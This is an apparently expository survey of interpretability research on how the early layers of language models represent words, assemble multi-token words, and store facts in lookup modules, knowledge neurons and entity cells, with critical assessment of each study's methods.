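Some grouping of related forms seems to exist by layer 7 of 28, within the first third of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on random labels falls from 0.867 at the embedding to 0.662 at a quarter of the depth, while accuracy on real lexemes falls only from 0.864 to 0.794. The exact form therefore becomes harder to recover more quickly than the dictionary word does. This is modest evidence for a lexicon, since related forms often share spelling and word fragments, so a model could group them without storing anything about their meaning.

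In the same table, accuracy for Russian triples between the embedding and layer 7, so word identity is not always clearest at the start. This is probably because the tokenizer splits many Russian words into fragments, and the last fragment's representation contains nothing about the earlier ones until attention combines their information.

Li and Subramani also probed checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Probes identified inflection with high accuracy from the earliest checkpoints, and that accuracy changed little afterwards. Accuracy for lexemes tended to decline as training went on, while selectivity rose slowly, mainly in the middle and late layers. The Pythia checkpoints begin at step 1 of 143,000, when the model can hardly have learned any vocabulary. If a probe identifies lexemes better in barely trained models than in finished ones, its accuracy mostly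 reflects embeddings carried up the residual stream. Results from the middle layers support the same interpretation, since probes there identified the lexeme with an accuracy of about 0.2 to 0.4 from the attention outputs, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream.

These results don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Li and Subramani intervened on inflection, for example by adding the average difference between "-ing" forms and past-tense forms to the state of a past-tense verb. In most models, this changed the inflection predicted by their linear probe in at least 98% of cases, but Li and Subramani did not check whether the model's output also changed.

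### Token identity at mid-depth

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, asked a narrower question, namely whether a probe can recover the input token itself. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, which developers train to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For each layer they trained a linear map and compared its output with the model's input embeddings. The score of token $v$ is

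$$s_l(v) = \cos\big(W_l h^{(l)} + b_l,\; e_v\big)$$

where $e_v$ is the token's input embedding, and $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the trained parameters. The probe resembles a tuned lens aimed at the current token instead of the next one. Rizwan and colleagues report no control task. That matters less here than for lexemes, because they treat the result as a measure of word identity and nothing more.

Accuracy was highest in the first layers, as in the lexeme experiments. It fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the output. The English lexeme probes show a similar dip in several models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, linear probe accuracy falls from 0.944 at the embedding to 0.694 at half depth, then rises to 0.792 at three-quarters depth.

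Rizwan and colleagues place the valley at 40% to 60% of a model's depth. People who use hidden states as text embeddings often assume that the states move from wording towards meaning with depth, which Rizwan and colleagues call a fragile assumption. On a standard benchmark for such embeddings, performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also stagnated or dropped in this region, but clustering and reranking did not show the same dip. In most of the models, a prompt's hidden states are also most compressed there, meaning they vary along fewer directions. Compression can't fully explain the valley, though, because one embedding model had a similar valley with roughly constant compression.

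### Paraphrases and distractors

A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues needs no trained probe. They took triplets of texts consisting of an anchor, a paraphrase with the same meaning and a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. One anchor from CounterFact is "Justin Fleming was originally from". Its paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". They represented each text by a single vector, either the average of its hidden states or the state at the last token, and scaled it to length 1. With $D_l$ for the distance between two such vectors at layer $l$, the success rate over $N$ triplets of anchor $a$, paraphrase $p$ and distractor $q$ is

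$$\mathrm{SR}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,p,q)} \mathbf{1}\big[D_l(a,p) < \min\{D_l(a,q),\, D_l(p,q)\}\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the two texts with the same meaning are the closest pair, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.80 between anchor and paraphrase, 0.90 between anchor and distractor, and 0.75 between paraphrase and distractor. The corresponding distances are 0.63, 0.45 and 0.71, so the anchor and distractor are the closest pair and the triplet is a failure. If the three distances were in random order, a third of triplets would succeed on average.

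Similar wording caused failures at every depth, most often around the valley. Averaged states did better than last-token states on CounterFact, and only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. The embedding models had almost perfect scores on CounterFact, but this is weak evidence that they grasp meaning, since a model can pass by noticing that two of the three texts share a name. They did much worse on image captions that differed only in an attribute or relation, such as open and closed pizza boxes.

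Wording has the most influence on similarity in the layers where a probe recovers the token least accurately. These results are compatible because distance depends on all the directions in the hidden state, weighted by their size, while a probe can use a small one and ignore the rest. Li and Subramani found that a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet the linear probe still identified inflection there with an accuracy above 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 2,051 directions to account for the same share of the variance.

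Base and instruction-tuned models had closely matching success rates up to about mid-depth, after which the tuned models improved faster. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the earlier layers little and mainly adapts the later ones. The lexeme probes offer some support. The difference in linear accuracy between Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version grows steadily from 0.000 at the embedding to 0.034 at the last layer, but Qwen2.5 7B shows no such trend. Matching scores do not prove that the hidden states are the same, and the comparison covers only ordinary instruction tuning. In a separate experiment, Rizwan and colleagues found that wording also affects how far an edit to a model's facts spills over to other prompts.

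### Word senses

Word-sense tests come closer to measuring meaning than lexeme accuracy does, since a copy of the token could explain lexeme accuracy, while word-sense tests can hold the word constant. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, give the example of "current", which can refer to electricity, a bank account or the ocean. The embedding is the same in all three cases, apart from any positional information, so a later difference between the states must come from the context.

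Marques and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zhu Liu and co-authors tested the 32 layers of Llama-2 using the Word-in-Context task, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Information about word senses peaked around layers 6 to 8, or 19% to 25% of the way up. This is better evidence than the lexeme probes provide that early layers process word meaning, although distinguishing the senses of "current" requires no facts about any particular current.

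*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points to a similar depth in Llama-2-13B. Its measure of lexical identity, based on cosine similarity, is lower when a model separates senses more clearly. The score falls from 0.91 at the embedding to 0.26 at layer 10 of 40, then rises to 0.48 by layer 20. The paper gives scores for every fifth layer, so the true minimum may be a few layers away.

Other models and methods place word senses at different depths. Marques and colleagues also summarise a 2026 study in which Scott and colleagues examined GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and came together again by the last layer, even though the models' predictions for them kept diverging. Rizwan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Gemma 3 12B, using linear probes trained on the 1,000 most common senses in a labelled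 corpus. Accuracy dropped at mid-depth and then partly recovered, and the later layers did no better than the early ones. Their probe could have used word identity, since knowing the word is often enough to guess its usual sense. That would explain why its accuracy curve resembles the one for token identity. The Word-in-Context result doesn't have this weakness, but it comes from one older model.

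### The BERT-era hierarchy

Many expectations about early layers go back to work on BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions. According to Li and Subramani's summary, researchers found surface features and morphology in the lower layers, syntax in the middle, and meaning and context at the top. One 2020 study located lexical information mainly in the lower layers, and a 2019 study found that hidden states become more specific to their context with depth. The order resembled the steps of a traditional language-processing program. By 2022, other researchers were arguing that the evidence for this sequence was less clear-cut.

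Newer results agree that word identity is easy to read in the early layers, but they conflict with the rest of the proposed sequence from word form to meaning. Linear probes can read inflection at every depth, whereas it should fade after the lower layers if morphology belongs there. In the models that Rizwan and colleagues tested, word identity and meaning both become harder to read around the middle layers, and identity then partly recovers, so identity does not give way smoothly to meaning.

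Architectures differ most clearly in where they separate word senses. On the measure in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, BERT separates senses best at layer 9 of 12, which fits the view from earlier BERT studies that early layers deal only with form, whereas Llama-2-13B does so at around a quarter of its depth. A decoder's last layers keep less about the current word, possibly because the model has to predict the next token from its final states. An engineer who relied on the BERT studies when editing a Llama model's early layers could change how it interprets words, even if no facts were stored there.

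## How models assemble words from tokens

When a tokenizer splits a word into fragments, the embedding table has no entry for the whole word, so the model has to build a representation of it. This process, which researchers call detokenization, probably explains why the lexeme probes did so much better on Russian words at layer 7 of 28 than at the embedding. It also affects factual recall, because a model that fails to assemble a name may be unable to recall anything about the person or thing the name refers to, wherever the model stores the facts.

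### Two steps at the last fragment

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Because of the causal mask, the model can only combine all three pieces at the last one, "appiness". In the first few layers, attention brings information from "un" and "h" into that token's hidden state. MLP layers then respond to the combination by adding a vector for the whole word, which gradually comes to dominate the hidden state.

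To test the attention step, Kaplan and colleagues measured attention weights for 5,571 two-token words in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, the second token attended to the first much more than single-token words attended to the token before them. In layers 3 to 17, it attended less. The model seems to collect information from the first token in the early layers and make little use of that token afterward.

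To test the MLP step, researchers split words that normally have a single token, such as "eating", into a root and a suffix. They then found the MLP layers whose output at the suffix matched the whole word and set those outputs to zero. This affected only about 5% of the layers, but the share of words readable from the suffix's hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random made almost no difference.

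They then repeated the procedure with country names in the prompt "The capital of [country] is". With the names split in two, the model gave the right capital in 88% of cases. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing the ones that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The experiment did not target the capitals themselves. The model may have stopped recognising the country, so the fall to 41% alone does not show that those MLP layers stored the capitals.

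### Reading the word from a hidden state

Kaplan and colleagues used two methods to find out when the whole word becomes readable. They artificially split words that have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked at each layer which input embedding best matched the last fragment's state. This is the logit lens with input embeddings instead of output embeddings, because the aim is to identify the current word. They also introduced typos such as "develpoment", which force the tokenizer to split the word.

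Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers used Patchscopes, a 2024 technique in which a model decodes a hidden state into text. They ran a passage containing the word through the model, took the hidden state at the word's last fragment, and inserted it as X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". They counted the word as retrieved if the model wrote out all its fragments.

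| Words in Llama2-7B | Method | Best single layer | Readable in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, split artificially | Input-embedding lens | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| One token, split by a typo | Input-embedding lens | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Several tokens | Patchscopes | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most words become readable after 3 to 5 layers, and some only after 15. The range of 3 to 5 fits the Patchscopes results better than the lens results, which don't show high accuracy until layer 8. Some of this difference probably comes from the methods. Patchscopes inserts the state at the model's input, so the second run may finish assembling a word that was only partly complete. The lens is stricter because the state has to resemble one particular embedding. Neither method gives the exact layer at which the model completes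 the word.

### Gaps in the inner lexicon

From these results, Kaplan and colleagues infer an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary and located mainly in the MLP layers. They call it a "soft" lexicon because several vectors may combine to represent one word and the model may retrieve a word in more than one layer.

The model never repeated 22.6% of the multi-token words, whichever layer the state came from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's lexicon, and another of their experiments partly supports this. They used a classifier to distinguish the last-token states of real words from those of nonwords made by shuffling fragments. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32. The real words it misclassified as nonwords were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". If models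 learn entries only for words they see often, many uncommon names would also lack entries.

But failing to repeat a word doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The hidden state may represent the word in a form that the model cannot use at its input. The information may also remain spread over the word's tokens, where later layers can still use it.

Successful repetition is also ambiguous, because a state that merely listed "un", "h" and "appiness" would let the model repeat "unhappiness" without having an entry for the word. The typo results are better evidence of a stored word. The fragments of "develpoment" do not spell "development", but in most cases the state came to match the embedding of the correct form. The 100 tokens of preceding text may have helped, but retrieval was only slightly lower without them.

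Kaplan and colleagues also turned the assembled states into new vocabulary entries for Llama2-7B, training only two small correction matrices. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted the new entries correctly 40.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% for entries made by averaging the fragments' embeddings. The assembled states therefore contain useful information that the averages lack.

### Separating attention from the MLP layer

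Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to separate the two steps. They split single-token words into fragments and measured success by canonicity. Canonicity is the cosine similarity, near the top of the model, between the state at the last fragment and the state the model produces when it receives the word as one token.

The measure predicts the model's behaviour fairly well. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model still continues with words such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats "d" as the start of a new word.

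Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a fragment. They copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how much of the gap to the successful word's representation this closed. The table gives canonicity in brackets.

| Shared fragment | Successful split | Failed split | Gap closed by attention in layer 1 | Largest share closed by an MLP layer |
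|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | 28% |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

In the first kind of pair, the embedding of "or" is the same in both runs, so the difference must come through attention. In the second, attention brings almost the same information from "fo" in both runs, and the outcome depends on how the MLP layer combines it with the last fragment. Both effects were strongest in the second of Llama2-7B's 32 layers (layer 1, counting from zero). Patching attention in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

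Together, three attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, closed 39% of the gap. Their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Attention therefore supplies information about the first fragment, and it is mainly the MLP layer that turns this information into a representation of the word.

Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP layer composes the word continuously rather than looking it up, as an inner lexicon would. When they multiplied the layer's output by a factor rising from 0 to 1, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because they scaled the output after the layer had produced it. Even a vector retrieved whole from a table would have a gradual effect when added in increasing amounts. The coefficients in the key-value account of Geva and colleagues also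 vary continuously. The score of 0.78 at zero is more informative, since it shows that the model can do much of the assembly without this MLP layer. Removing the MLP output of the layer below did comparable damage, while removing MLP outputs beyond layer 3 had a negligible effect.

### Longer words and other models

Models need more layers to assemble longer words. When only the first fragment differed between the two runs, the state at the last fragment had enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The middle fragments relay information to the last fragment. Corrupting all their states at layer 2 lowered canonicity at the last fragment by 9% in three-token words and by 21% in five-token words.

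Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers involved depended on how the model represents position. The steps took 1 to 5 layers in Llama and other models with rotary position embeddings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens. They took 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2. BLOOM-7B1, which uses another relative scheme, fell in between. Overall, detokenization was concentrated in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

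This is the best evidence that early layers perform a specific lexical function, but it covers only words that have their own token, because measuring canonicity requires the intact word as a reference. Rare words and proper names often lack their own token, so the finding may not extend to many of the subjects that matter most in research on factual recall.

### Detokenization in the weights

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the attention step in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, without running it on any text. The input to the first layer is a token embedding plus a position vector, so the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ splits into six terms. One of them depends on how well the two tokens go together:

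$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the token embeddings, $W$ combines the query and key matrices of one attention head, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from the rescaling step.

Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In one head, "sap", which completes "sapiens", scored highest, followed by "Al", which completes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top matches included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, the same head ranked frequent token pairs above others with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Two of the remaining terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens.

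These results don't depend on a choice of prompts, which is an advantage over most interpretability experiments. But they explain only part of the process, because Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model avoids merging a complete word with its neighbour. They suggest that the first layer may capture the main mechanism in such a small model. Busigin and Pinter's results make that doubtful for models with learned positions, which needed at least five layers. The link between "Michael" and "Jackson" also reflects how often the two tokens occur together, and contains nothing about the singer's life.

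### Token erasure

As a model forms a representation of a whole word, the word's individual tokens become harder to detect. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the token at a given position and its neighbours. At the last token of names from CounterFact, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy on both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop. The same drop occurred at the end of multi-token words such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

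Feucht and colleagues turned this token erasure into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens:

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

Each $D$ measures the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probes assign to the correct token. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token at its own position. At every position in the sequence, probes also predict the two preceding tokens. $D_{\text{inside}}$ adds up the drops for preceding tokens that belong to the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ adds up the drops for those that come before it. For "Cal", "g", "ary", three of these predictions are of tokens inside the word and three are of tokens before it. If the probability drops by 0.8 for the last token and for each prediction inside the word, and by 0.1 for each prediction before the word, the score is $(0.8 + 2.4 - 0.3)/7 = 0.41$.

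They used the score to list each model's implicit vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7B, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences were multi-token words or named entities, but the list included less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or named entities, although others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists". The score is therefore a poor way to list a model's implicit vocabulary, even if the erasure is real.

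Erasure partly answers the objection that Patchscopes might be reading a list of fragments, because a plain list is less likely to be in the state if a linear probe can no longer find the fragments there. But "erasure" is too strong a word, since the information has probably changed form. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the input remains recoverable in principle, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments the model could still write out the fragments.

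### Rebuilding words from characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions spelled out one character at a time. They counted a normal token as recovered if it appeared among the five closest input embeddings at any position. In the best layers, they recovered between 51.1% and 96.8% of the tokens, depending on the model and the set of questions.

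To test whether the models use these words, Yang and colleagues removed the direction of each word's output embedding from the states at its characters, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in early layers and hardly at all when it began in late ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in early layers, but removing them there greatly reduced accuracy. A removal that begins early also covers more layers, which might explain part of the pattern.

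A second intervention tests the assembly step more directly by blocking attention between the characters of the same word. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three main models, and blocking it from early layers onward lowered accuracy much more than blocking it late.

The recovery score is a poor guide to how well different models handle character input. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 53.8 and lost 2.3 points of accuracy when it received characters, while Llama-3.2-3B had a recovery score of 69.9 and lost 35.8 points. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output embeddings, and its states may not resemble the input embeddings. Its assembled words would then be harder to detect with this method, and removing output embeddings might miss the directions that the method did detect.

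### Engram, a lookup table for short sequences

If early layers spend their capacity on putting familiar sequences together, a designer could supply those sequences ready-made. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did this with Engram, a module developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. At "Wales" in "Princess of Wales", Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalisation. A fixed hash function converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables of trained vectors, and the module joins the retrieved rows into one vector $e$. It then calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

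$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the current hidden state, $d$ is its length, $W_K$ is a trained matrix, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and RMSNorm is a rescaling step. The module adds $\alpha W_V e$ to the residual stream, where $W_V$ is another trained matrix. The original version then adds a small correction from nearby positions. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses the retrieved vector when that vector conflicts with the context. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opened at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way".

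In tests of a single Engram module at each layer of a 12-layer model, layer 2 gave the lowest prediction error, with a loss of 1.770 compared with 1.808 without Engram. The benefit shrank at deeper layers. The Engram paper explains that an early lookup spares the model the work of assembling tokens, but that the gate needs at least one round of attention to judge the context. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768. The paper's main model, with 27 billion parameters and 30 layers, has modules at layers 2 and 15.

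When Cheng and colleagues switched off both Engram modules in the trained model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tasks, with the lowest figure on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading tasks, where the answer comes from a passage in the prompt. They conclude that Engram is the model's primary store of factual knowledge, but warn that the model never trained without the modules, so switching them off may hurt performance for reasons other than lost knowledge.

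The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Answering a trivia question depends on recognising a name, so a model that had lost its ready-made representation of "Princess of Wales" could fail even if later layers still stored the facts about her. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with country names shows how large such an effect can be. Cheng and colleagues also removed both modules together, so their result doesn't separate the effect of layer 2 from that of layer 15, which is halfway up the model.

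The Engram paper uses an earlier Patchscopes reading of "Diana, Princess of Wales" to illustrate what Engram replaces. States from the first two layers produced a description of Wales as a country, the state from layer 5 produced the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and the state from layer 6 produced Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. This suggests that the model assembles the name over several early layers. As with LexFrame, though, the biographical details could have come from the later layers that the state passes through.

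*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model that uses the same design, with 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules. These are again in the second and fifteenth layers, which DeepSeek chose to balance memory use during training. Engineers decide where to put such a table, and training fills it wherever it is. Engram shows that a lookup in an early layer can take over work that the model would otherwise do through computation. It can't show where a model without a table keeps its facts, or that such a model keeps them in one place. Cheng and colleagues' comparison model, which had the same total number of parameters but no Engram, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for the version with Engram, so it had evidently learned almost as many of these facts in its ordinary weights.

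## Single neurons for named entities in the first layers

A model without a lookup table like Engram might still learn something similar in its ordinary weights. A few of the many thousands of neurons in its MLP layers might each respond to one named entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris. If those neurons were in the first layers, and the model needed them to answer questions about the entity, they would be much more direct evidence than a probe can provide that factual recall depends on early layers.

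A neuron here means one key and its value in the key-value account of Geva and colleagues. The key is the detector and sets the activation $a_j$. The value $v_j$ is the write vector, so the neuron adds $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream. Because the write vector is part of the weights, the prompt can change only how much of that direction the neuron adds.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, began this line of work with BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank, and scored each neuron at the position of the blank:

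$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = \bar{a}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{a}_j)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{a}_j$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. Because only one neuron changes at a time, the integral equals $P(\bar{a}_j) - P(0)$. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.40 normally and 0.34 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.06.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for most phrasings of the question, hoping to filter out those that responded to wording or grammar. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. When the researchers changed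 the neurons' write vectors to replace one answer with another, the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they made the same change to random neurons.

These results provide little evidence about early layers. The answer may already be in the residual stream at the position of the blank near the top of the model, and the neurons may only help to output it.

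### Objections to knowledge neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, which has 12 layers, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" in layer 10 and another for "these" and "those" in layer 9 (counting from zero). Suppressing the plural neuron also made words such as "both" and "several" less likely, although the search hadn't used them, as well as "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but usually comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold "token expression patterns", which partly follow how often words occur together, and that such patterns do not amount to knowledge.

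They also found that suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner, so a neuron can measurably shift probabilities without changing the model's choice. Grammar neurons don't rule out fact neurons, but they show that the search method will find a few influential neurons for many kinds of regularity.

Dai and colleagues had assumed that different phrasings of a fact share the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in three models by measuring what share of a fact's neurons appeared for more than one phrasing. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three search methods, and the average share for inconsistent facts was 3%. Erasing the neurons found with one phrasing of such a fact had a success score of 0.34 on that phrasing and 0.04 on the others.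 Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score on the others to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons are tied more to the question than to the fact. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), a study of knowledge neurons across languages, describes a related complication: separate sets of neurons can each express the same fact.

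*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) repeated the attribution step in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts, so they could hardly be specific to one fact. Zeroing the top 20 together raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. But a positive score means that zeroing that neuron alone lowers the probability, so either the neurons interact or the ranking included negative scores. Balogh argues that using attribution to locate facts confuses influence with storage. His evidence comes from one layer of one small model, and he leaves open whether the same holds for BERT.

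### Entity cells

In April 2026, researchers reported a different kind of neuron, which they called an entity cell. The name alludes to the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The researchers searched seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity at the position of its name. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

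They first recorded each neuron's mean activation $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on 399 general statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". For each entity they then ran two prompts $x_i$ that contained its name and calculated a stability score:

$$z_j(x_i) = \frac{a_j(x_i) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad S_j = \frac{\big(\mathrm{mean}_i\; z_j(x_i)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}_i\; z_j(x_i)}$$

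The neuron with the highest score in the whole model became the entity's candidate cell. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its activations on two Obama prompts are 4.2 and 4.7. Its $z$ values are 8 and 9, with a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it scores $8.5^2/0.5 = 144.5$. A neuron with $z$ values of 14 and 4 has a slightly higher mean but scores only $9^2/5 = 16.2$.

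Two prompts are very few for such a score. A neuron with $z$ values of 2.00 and 2.02 would score 404 and beat both of the others, although it barely responds to Obama. Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million MLP neurons, so some such coincidences are likely. The score may also favour early layers, where the state at a name contains less information from the rest of the prompt and so varies less between prompts.

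The researchers published the neuron for each of the 200 entities they tested. The following distribution comes from sorting that list by layer and counting how many neurons passed the suppression test described below.

| Layer (of 28, counting from zero) | Candidate cells | Passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 59 | 41 |
| 2 | 62 | 43 |
| 3 | 35 | 26 |
| 4 | 18 | 13 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
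| 22 and 27 | 2 | 0 |

Layers 0 to 5 contain 99% of the cells, and layers 1 and 2 contain 60%. The two cells outside these layers are for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also common words. In layer 0, the model has hardly begun to combine the tokens of a name, and many of the failures there are for names with an unspecific last word, such as "Back to the Future" and "Confederate States of America".

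### Suppressing and activating a cell

To test whether the model depends on a neuron, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. When they did this to the Obama neuron, in layer 2, the model stopped recalling facts about Obama but still recalled facts about Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed automated checks, which also took each neuron's layer into account.

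The most extreme setting, a factor of −3, changes the residual stream by $-4a_j v_j$, four times the change from zeroing the activation ($-a_j v_j$). The reversed write vector could cancel information about Obama that other neurons had supplied. An answer that disappears only at negative factors is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on that neuron in ordinary use. The selectivity of the effect is harder to dismiss, since an arbitrary change of the same size would probably have damaged the answers about Trump too.

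The second test asks whether a cell is enough to bring back the facts without the name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X. At that position, in the cell's layer, they set every neuron to its average activation across entities, and then set the entity's own cell to

$$m_j + \alpha\,(c_j - m_j)$$

where $m_j$ is the cell's average activation and $c_j$ is its activation for the right entity. They tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity.

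The model could answer 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 accepted entities when given the name. On these 109, activating the right neuron succeeded in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for controls. Counting by entity, 41 of 79 passed with a single neuron. Using the five highest-ranked neurons instead added only one entity, so the effect seems to come from individual neurons.

The choice of $\alpha$ inflates the success rate compared with a fixed setting, as the researchers acknowledge. If a cell's average activation is 0.5 and its value for Obama is 4.5, $\alpha = 200$ sets it to 800.5, which is probably far outside the range seen in normal text. The standard for success is also lenient. An entity could pass if the correct answer regained 30% of the probability it had with the name present and beat both controls by a small margin. An answer with an original probability of 0.50 would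 need only 0.15, and a wrong answer could still be more probable. Most of the scoring used only the answer's first token, so a cell that merely made related words more likely could get some credit.

The average-entity state limits the claim in another way, because it may already signal to the later layers that X is a well-known name. The neuron would then only have to specify which one. The experiment shows that a single neuron can make the difference between a generic entity and Obama, but not that it can produce Obama's identity without that starting state.

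### Aliases, misspellings and shared cells

The researchers also checked whether a cell depends on how the name is written. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. The abbreviation and the full name have hardly any text in common, so this is good evidence against a detector for one particular token. It also fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that early layers can repair a misspelled word.

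In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the search picked the same neuron as in the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. If the neurons' stability scores were coincidental, the picks would probably not match so often after retraining. The match is less surprising, though, if instruction tuning leaves early layers mostly unchanged, as Rizwan and colleagues concluded.

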